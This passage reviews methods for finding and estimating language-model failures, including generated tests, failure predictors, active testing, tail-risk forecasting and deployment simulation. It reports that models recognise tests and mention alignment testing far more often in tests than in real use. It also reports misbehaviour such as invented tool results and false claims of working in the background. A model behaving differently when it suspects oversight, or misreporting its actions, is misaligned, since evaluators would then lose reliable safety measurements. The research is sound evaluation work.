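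The SEA paper compares SEA with two other methods, all using GPT-4o as the generator. One of them, AutoBencher, retrieves articles on a given topic and builds a benchmark from them. With the same number of questions, the models got 38% of SEA's questions wrong on average and 30% of AutoBencher's. The reported cost per error was $0.006 for SEA and $0.054 for AutoBencher.

The other method, Automated Capability Discovery, has a language model invent tasks without a reference text. It found between 3 and 13 failed tasks per model, at $3.595 each, so the paper describes SEA, at $0.006 per error, as 599 times cheaper. But that ratio compares failed tasks with single wrong answers, since the $0.006 matches the paper's cost figures only if every wrong answer counts as an error. SEA found 203 to 355 error paragraphs per model, at about 17 cents each, which is roughly 21 times cheaper than Automated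 Capability Discovery's cost per failed task.

The quality of SEA's questions is also uncertain. Five students checked 1,000 of them against the source paragraphs and found every answer correct. But when Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant facts for 1,000 questions it had got wrong, it still answered only 28.6% correctly. They conclude that the model relies on its memory even when the prompt contradicts it. It would be odd for a model to miss about 70% of questions when the prompt contains the answers, so some questions may have flaws that the students' check didn't cover, such as two defensible options.

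Many of the failures are also about obscure facts, such as the year James B. Stump received his doctorate. These are real gaps in knowledge, but few users would ask about them. The failures aren't specific to one model either. DeepSeek-V3 answered 49% of the questions from its own search correctly, and six other models scored between 35% and 56% on the same questions.

Song and colleagues hoped to widen the search with a failure predictor that needed only the paragraph. They took 4,402 paragraphs from a longer search against GPT-4o, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on some of them, and held out the others for testing. The two sizes of BERT they tried were right about 66% and 68% of the time. They don't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, so the predictor may have learned very little. The task was also unusually hard, because the search had already selected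 paragraphs that resembled failures.

### Writing questions from a model's mistakes

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, use the tested model's output to guide the writing of new questions. They first run the model on an existing dataset and save its reasoning. The generator, which they call an evaluator agent, receives examples of right and wrong answers, writes a hypothesis about the model's weaknesses, and then writes a question to test it. A stronger model judges whether the question is correct, difficult and on topic. An embedding check removes questions too similar to the original dataset or to one another. The tested model then answers the question, and the generator uses the result to revise its hypothesis.

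The researchers tried this on contract law, common misconceptions, forecasting and politeness judgements, and in searches for harmful behaviour. The tested models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama models.

GPT-4o wrote contract law questions for Llama 3.1 405B and for another copy of itself. The questions were significantly harder when GPT-4o saw examples marked by whether the target model got them right or wrong than when it saw random questions without the target's answers. More examples helped, up to about 16 or 32. Including the target's reasoning made the legal questions harder still, but it didn't help with questions about misconceptions. An earlier method, "report cards", which summarises a model's answers in words, produced about equally hard questions, but it took nearly twice as many model calls.

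A 40-question evaluation uses about 10,000 output tokens and a million input tokens, or about 25,000 input tokens per question, partly because the generator has to read so many examples. The judge rejected 40% to 70% of proposals, and the similarity check removed another 20% to 50%. If the second range applies to the proposals that passed the judge, between 15% and 48% of all proposals survived. The paper measures how hard the questions were rather than how many failures were found per dollar, so it can't be compared with SEA on cost.

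In the forecasting tests, a model fails when its probability estimates are inconsistent with each other, so no answer key is needed. The model estimates the chance of event A, the chance of B given A, and the chance of both. The product of the first two should equal the third. Estimates of 60%, 50% and 50% are inconsistent because the third should be 30%, and their inconsistency score is about 0.32. Brown and colleagues averaged over five forecasts per question and searched until they had 30 questions with scores above 0.30, then had the generator write 30 more like them. The average inconsistency on the resulting set was twice that on the original questions, though some of the increase comes from having kept high-scoring questions. The scores also depended heavily on which model generated the questions. GPT-4o's score was 0.33 on questions from Llama 3.1 70B and 0.62 on questions from DeepSeek-R1.

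There is little evidence that the other questions are valid. Twenty people checked 20 questions about misconceptions, and the majority always agreed with the judging model, but individual checkers agreed with one another only 71% of the time. One of the legal questions shown in the paper has a wrong answer key, so a model that read the contract clause correctly would fail it. The clause excuses inaccuracies that don't seriously harm the company, but according to the key, the company's statements must be accurate "without regard to any exceptions".

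### Letting a predictor choose the examples

ProEval, from Google DeepMind, comes closest to the full loop. Its failure predictor is a Gaussian process, which estimates the result for a new input $x$ from results on similar inputs. It gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which is larger when the tester hasn't run similar inputs. The predictor starts from other models' results, then updates after each run of the model under test.

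The search first finds inputs that might plausibly fail, meaning those for which

$$\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\ge\lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the threshold for failure and $\beta$ sets how much an input's uncertainty helps it qualify. Among the inputs that qualify, the search picks the most uncertain. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0$, and one input has a prediction of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.1, while another has a prediction of 0.55 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Both qualify, and the search picks the second because its result will be more informative.

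The tester can run the chosen inputs directly or give them as examples to a generator, which has to identify what they have in common and write harder questions. Another version also assigns each new question a topic, to keep the generator from only writing variations on its examples. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested these methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3 Pro as the generator and 100 questions per run. Besides GSM8K, they used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps. The table gives the share of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, using OpenAI's embeddings without further tuning.

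| Source of the test questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pool, chosen at random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Existing pool, chosen by the predictor | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| Written without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Written from random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Written from the predictor's examples | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Written from the predictor's examples, on a set topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

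The best evidence for the predictor is the comparison between its examples and random ones, because the generator and instructions were otherwise the same. The predictor's examples raised the failure rate more than fourfold on GSM8K and nearly twofold on StrategyQA. But on StrategyQA, the model failed less often on questions written on a set topic than on questions written without guidance, contrary to the paper's statement that its methods consistently did better.

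Writing questions didn't find many more failures than choosing them from the pool, and on StrategyQA it found fewer. Its advantage is variety. The failures chosen from the pool scored 0.54 and 0.55 on the paper's measure of diversity, while the written ones scored between 0.71 and 0.74. (The paper describes scores of 0.90 or more as highly diverse, but its formula can't give more than 0.75.)

GPT-5 failed on 18.9% of StrategyQA-style questions written using a tuned version of the predictor and set topics, compared with 5.1% of those written without guidance. Guidance therefore still helped against a stronger model, although GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026.

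### Building on the questions that produced failures

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, use neither a trained predictor nor a fixed pool. They arrange their tests in a tree, in which each question is a variation on the one above it. If the search has written $N(v)$ questions starting from question $v$, and $E(v)$ of them have failed, the observed failure rate is $E(v)/N(v)$. To decide which question to develop further, the search computes

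$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $u$ is the question above $v$. The square root gives a bonus to questions that the search has tried less often. With $\beta=1$ and 20 tests under $u$, a question with four failures in ten tests scores 0.95 and one with no failures in two tests scores 1.22. The search tries the second, because two tests are too few to write it off.

The generator, GPT-5.2 in the main experiment, either makes a small change to the question or moves to a topic the search hasn't covered. It can search the web and run Python code to find or check the answer. Each search allowed 100 tests per benchmark. Across 12 models and five benchmarks, the models failed between 31% and 90% of the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the range was 71% to 90%. The same model failed 38% to 67% of the tests from AutoDetect, an earlier system for finding weaknesses, and 35%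 to 46% of those from PAIR, which was designed to get around a model's safeguards. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, since ProbeLLM also benefited from its tools.

Writing, answering and grading a test cost less than 10 cents on average. At a failure rate of 36%, each failure cost at most about 27 cents, compared with 17 cents per error paragraph for SEA, although the models and prices differ. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's answer keys to be correct. If a model appears to fail 31% of the questions, the other 6.4% of keys could account for about a fifth of those failures.

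*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to unwanted behaviour. Its tool, SURF, starts from a written description of the behaviour and searches over properties of the prompt, gradually focusing on combinations that have produced the behaviour. Like ProbeLLM, SURF needs only the model's answers, but it has to run each prompt on the model to score it.

### When the generator exploits the predictor

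A predictor that works well on ordinary inputs can be wrong about inputs written to score highly. Suppose 2% of a generator's candidates get high scores and really fail, while 1% get high scores but pass. Two-thirds of the flagged candidates are then real failures. Now suppose the tester trains the generator to raise the predicted risk, and it learns that padding a question with digits raises the score more easily than making the question harder. If real failures double to 4% of candidates while false alarms rise tenfold to 10%, only 29% of flagged candidates are real failures.

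Merely choosing among more candidates can have a milder form of this effect, and probably did in the search for humanoid falls. There is less direct evidence for text, because none of SEA, adaptive evaluation, ProEval and ProbeLLM trained its generator to raise a failure predictor's score.

One remedy is to retrain the predictor on the false alarms, as in the example of the film's budget. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly updates a predictor while a model is being trained. The predictor, a BERT model, reads each question and estimates how often the model being trained will succeed, and training skips questions that model seems certain to get right or wrong. Because the predictor keeps learning from new results, its estimates can follow the model as it improves. However, retraining can't help if the grader records faulty questions as real failures.

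Generators can also drift away from realistic questions. Starting from existing text limits this drift, which matters partly because a model may detect from an odd prompt that it is being tested. ProEval and SEA start from existing text, as does *D²Evo* (2026), which trains one model to write practice questions for another. To avoid trivial or impossible questions, D²Evo starts the question-writing model from real questions of medium difficulty and gives it full reward only if the other model's success rate on the new question falls within a set range.

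The bigger problem for weak generators is writing questions that are too easy. *Ask-E* (2026) has models write questions that one solver should answer correctly and a weaker one should not. The worse a model was at this task, the larger the share of its questions that were too easy.

### Questions without a valid answer

The easiest way for a generator to make a good model fail is to write a question that nobody can answer. One of the failures ProEval presents is a question about a rug with a border, four identical square panels and fringe in the remaining space. The question asks for the area of the fringe but never gives the size of the panels.

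The team checked 80 of their generated questions by hand. The answer key, written by Gemini 3 Pro, was right for 72. On the other eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer as the key five times, a different wrong answer twice, and the right answer once, with flawed reasoning. In this sample, the errors in the key hid five real failures and created one false one. The team conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds, but eight questions are too few to establish that, and a stronger model under test would more often be marked wrong for a right answer.

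Automatic checks can remove many bad questions before a run. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a program wrote 5,673 variations on 100 problems. One check tested whether each variation kept the quantities needed for the answer, and others used language models to test whether the meaning had changed. These checks rejected 1,200 variations (21%).

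Computing the answer with a program prevents arithmetic mistakes in the answer key, but the question itself can still be invalid. *DRBENCHER* (2026) describes a system that generates research questions and computes their answers this way. People judged 76% of its questions valid. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, answered 20% correctly. If the grader marked the model wrong on every invalid question, those questions made up 30% of its apparent failures.

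The model's answers can also reveal faulty questions. *LongZero* (2026), a method for training models on long documents, reports that questions the model always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave different values for the same thing. It therefore keeps only questions that the model has answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. For Qwen3-8B, this left 13.1% of the questions.

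That rule suits training, but it would make a tester discard the most dependable failures. A tester who stopped after four matching results would have about a two-thirds chance of discarding a valid question that the model fails on 90% of tries. For testing, it is better to have people review the questions that models always fail. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, tested four models on 2,200 generated questions and used manual review for the 1,013 that no more than half of the models answered correctly, including 147 that none did.

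### Which features would help most

None of these systems compares text features, hidden states and demand ratings by how many valid new failures each helps to generate. ProEval compares only two versions of the same embedding, one untuned and one tuned on past results. For questions written from the predictor's examples, the untuned version found more failures on both GSM8K (27.7% against 20.7%) and StrategyQA (40.3% against 33.0%). With set topics, it found more on GSM8K but fewer on StrategyQA (26.0% against 33.0%). Tuning therefore did not reliably help.

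A fair comparison would keep the generator, the validity checks and the number of runs the same, and change only the features. People would then count the distinct failures on valid questions. The predictor would also have to screen the new questions before they are run. ProEval uses its predictor to choose the generator's examples, but then runs every question the generator writes.

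## Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use from selected tests

A model fails far more often on tests chosen or written to make it fail than in ordinary use, and the size of the gap depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI's safety reports include results on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares those results with what the released models did in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the challenging prompts about harassment, but only 63 of every 100,000 ordinary replies contained harassment, a rate about 330 times lower. For sexual content, the rates were 6.7% and 110 per 100,000, a difference of about 60 times. Sexual content therefore looked like a rarer problem than harassment in the tests, although it was more common in use.

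Dividing every test result by the same constant can't fix this. The tester needs importance weights, as in the simulators.

### Two groups with known weights

Correcting for how the tests were selected is easiest when the tester draws inputs from a pool and sets each input's chance of being drawn. Suppose a failure predictor splits a large pool of logged requests into two groups, and the tester runs 1,000 random requests from each.

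| | Marked risky | Marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of failure | 2% | 0.01% |
| Tests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures | 20 | 0.1 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The true failure rate is $0.05\times0.02+0.95\times0.0001$, or about 0.11%. The raw failure rate in the test is 20.1 in 2,000, or about 1%, which is nine times too high. The weights correct for this. Risky requests make up 5% of the pool but 50% of the tests, so each failure among them counts for a tenth. If $k_r$ risky and $k_s$ safe requests fail, the weighted estimate is

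$$\hat p = 0.05\times\frac{k_r}{1000}+0.95\times\frac{k_s}{1000},$$

which is right on average. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.05^2\times\frac{0.02\times0.98}{1000}+0.95^2\times\frac{0.0001\times0.9999}{1000}}\approx 0.037\%.$$

With 2,000 random tests, the error would be 0.074%, twice that of the weighted estimate, and matching the weighted estimate would take about 7,900 random tests. The square-root rule derived for the simulators would assign a little over 40% of the tests to the risky group, but this would hardly reduce the error further.

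The estimate is for the pool, so it applies to ordinary use only if the pool is a representative sample of what users send. Every request in the pool must also have some chance of selection, so a tester who ran only the 2,000 highest-scoring requests could not correct the result.

### What the safe group can hide

The expected number of failures in the safe group is only 0.1, so a test will find none there about nine times in ten. This has little effect on the estimate if the predictor is right, because safe requests contribute less than 0.01 percentage points to the true failure rate.

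But suppose the predictor has missed a whole kind of failure and the safe group really fails on 0.1% of requests. The true rate is then 0.195%. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 tests from the safe group would still show no failure, and the estimate would then be about 0.10%, half the true rate. As with the missed chicanes, the error bars would not reveal the problem. The calculated standard error would be about 0.022%, so the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.06% to 0.14% and exclude the true rate.

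By the $3/n$ rule, 1,000 tests from the safe group with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in that group, so the overall rate could be nearly 0.4%. To show that safe requests add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, a tester needs to test about 28,500 of them with no failures. Showing that the whole pool has a failure rate below 0.01% would take 30,000 random tests with no failures. The predictor therefore makes the estimate much more precise when it is right, but saves very few tests if the tester wants a guarantee that doesn't rely on it.

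Grading mistakes in the safe group also have a large effect on the estimate. One wrong answer key there adds 0.095 percentage points, nearly doubling it. The few failures in that group are therefore the first to regrade by hand.

### Active testing

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of selection active testing. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced it for cases where inputs are plentiful but correct answers are expensive. They pointed out that testing a model on the inputs it is least sure about, then taking a plain average, will tend to overestimate its errors. Their correction suits a pool of $N$ inputs from which the tester draws $M$, one at a time and without repeats. The $m$-th result gets the weight

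$$\frac{(M-m)+(N-M)/r_m}{N-m},$$

where $r_m$ is the chance of picking that input at that step, divided by the average chance for all the inputs still in the pool. If all the remaining inputs are equally likely, the weight is 1. It is also 1 if the tester runs the whole pool, since there is then nothing to correct. For the first of 100 tests from a pool of 1,000, an input with ten times the average chance of selection gets a weight of 0.19, and one with a tenth of the average chance gets 9.1.

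Kossen and colleagues recommend choosing inputs in proportion to their expected loss, which for a pass-or-fail loss is the predicted chance of failure. In the race-track example, this rule did no better than random testing, even with a perfect predictor. For counting failures, it is better to choose inputs in proportion to the square root of that chance. This objection is weaker for graded losses, such as the logarithmic loss in the next experiment.

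The 2021 method usually relied on a surrogate, a second model that predicts the correct answers, and retrained it as new labels came in. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt and then leaving the surrogate unchanged. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion, and the large model had to run only on the selected inputs. Across four text-classification tasks, the squared error of the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random testing. The median reduction was 32%, about the same as from running 47% more random tests.

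In one setting, the 70-billion-parameter surrogate did poorly because many of the dataset's labels were wrong. Berrada and colleagues also devised a way to estimate the error from a single round of testing by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. Like ordinary error bars, these intervals don't account for any kind of failure that never appeared in the tests.

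Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, extended active testing to models that write out their answers. They first gave each input its own weight, but this did no better than random testing. The surrogate sometimes had low uncertainty on questions where the model under test had high uncertainty. The tester rarely picked those questions, but when it picked one, that question's large weight dominated the estimate.

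Their solution resembles the two-group example. A smaller model answers every question in the pool ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then draws questions at random within each group. With $N_h$ questions in group $h$, and $p_h$ the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, the number of tests is proportional to

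$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\right).$$

On average, this method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random testing to reach the same precision. It reduces only the grading, because the smaller model still has to answer everything in the pool.

These savings are much smaller than the 14-fold and 34-fold reductions in the simulators, partly because the formula limits how unevenly tests can be divided. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the constant 0.75 prevents any group from getting more than 1.67 times as many tests per question as another. Language models also fail much more often on benchmarks than the simulated agents did, which reduces the possible savings. If half of the questions fail 40% of the time and the other half 10%, even the best division of tests between them saves only 17%.

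### Why newly written tests are harder to correct

A question written by a generator has weight $p_X(x)/q(x)$, and both parts are difficult to find. The tester might get $q(x)$ from the generator's token probabilities, though discarding and revising candidates changes it. The larger problem is $p_X(x)$, the chance that a user would send exactly this text. Most texts longer than a few words occur only once, so counting them in a log doesn't help.

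A language model trained on user requests could estimate $p_X(x)$, but small errors in its token probabilities multiply. If it overstates the probability of each token by 5%, the weight of a 100-token prompt will be $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, times too large.

A tester could instead sort the written questions by subject and measure how common each subject is among real requests. This gives a usable estimate only if the model fails on the written questions as often as on real ones about the same subject. A generator that builds on earlier failures is designed to write questions that the model fails on more often.

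The correction works for new inputs if the tester defines the input distribution by a formula, as with the maths templates discussed earlier, where the tester decides how often each name and number appears. Wu and Hilton (2024) used formally specified distributions to estimate the chance that a small language model would output a particular token, when that chance was too low to estimate by random sampling. They tried searching for inputs that produced the token and then reweighting them. They also tried fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolating. The search method gave better estimates than extrapolation.

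*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no suitable input, so the estimate falls to zero. The paper studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 in models with one to four layers. Its proposed method splits the rare event into a series of more likely stages, as subset simulation does, and works on the model's internal states instead of its text. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Testers therefore have to decide how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm before they choose an estimator.

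### Reweighting a model's answers

The weights are easier to compute for a model's answers than for its inputs, because the model assigns a probability to every token it writes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. They altered the model's hidden states to create an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Their estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer.

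Many queries have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each query, 74.0% of the queries got at least one harmful answer.

This method accurately estimates $f(x)$ for one wording of a query, but $f(x)$ can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every query. For one query, the chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. Even a perfect estimate for each test prompt would not show which prompts users will send. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

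### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues estimate how risky the worst query in a large deployment will be, using a much smaller sample in which no query may have failed yet. They measure each query's chance $p$ of producing a given harmful output, even if that chance is tiny, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in queries divides $-\ln p$ by the same factor, which is two in the made-up example below.

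| Number of queries | Chance of failure on the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million ($10^{-8}$) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 ($10^{-2}$) |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 ($10^{-1}$) |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but the forecast predicts that at least one query in a deployment of 100,000 would be dangerous.

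To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring this takes only a single pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all sample sizes.

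The average forecast error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method erred more often on the safe side, underestimating the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

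In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This result is encouraging because counting whole answers is closer to what a tester wants to measure, but the method took at least 100 answers per query. Angell and colleagues suggest their reweighting as a way to get these probabilities with less computation.

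The forecasts assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the sample, so a new kind of request could be far riskier than the fitted line predicts. Jones and colleagues tested the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the sample, while real ones can be millions of times larger.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. A language model then grades the new replies. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the share of bad replies is the forecast, and the method needs no failure predictor or weights.

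Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate, help with violent crime, invented tool results and false claims to be working in the background. For GPT-5.4, they improved the simulation after the model's release but fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

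The simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because the models passed every prompt about extremism before and after the change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, which Challenging Prompts don't fully cover, the simulation was right for 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

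The forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might come out as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted 1.7, which was too low by a factor of 21.

Assuming that each category's rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked surprisingly well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the true rate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers don't know beforehand which rates will change, so they can't simply pick the better method for each category.

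To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so those came from differences between the simulation and the live system rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The live system is hardest to copy for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original files and records of past tool responses. A model shown one real run and one simulated run then did no better than chance at picking the real one.

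Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents' work than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it is a poor sample of how people use agents. Weighted tests drawn from it would have the same limitation.

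### Whether the model recognises the test

Weights correct for how often an input occurs, but not for a model behaving differently because the input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

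A model that can recognise a test when asked may not suspect one while working. In the tests of misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use. The difference is still large, and it affects the tests where a model has the strongest incentive to behave well.

The conventional tests in this comparison didn't include Challenging Prompts, which come from real traffic. Requests that a failure predictor selects from logs should likewise be hard to recognise as tests, while those written by a generator are more likely to be recognisable. This is another reason to estimate failure rates from logged requests and use generated tests mainly to discover new kinds of failure.

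### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Will fairly common failures become more or less frequent with a new release? | Replay a random sample of recent conversations | Can't measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages |
| How often does the model fail on a large pool when failures are rare or grading is expensive? | Weighted tests from groups of known size | Failures in the group marked safe |
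| How often does one prompt produce a rare harmful answer? | Reweighted answers from an altered model | Applies to one wording and needs the model's weights |
| How risky will the worst of many queries be? | Extrapolation from the riskiest queries in a sample | Assumes that users keep sending the same mix of queries |
| What kinds of failure are possible? | Newly written tests | Gives no failure rate for ordinary use |

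Testers can also combine replay with weighted testing. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million random replays. Williams and colleagues propose sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias, though they haven't tested this. Suppose a failure predictor could pick out 1% of conversations that contained 90% of these failures. A million replays from that 1% would produce about nine failures on average, compared with 0.1 from a million random replays. The other 10% of the failures would occur in about one in 100 million of the remaining conversations, so a million replays from those would almost certainly find none.
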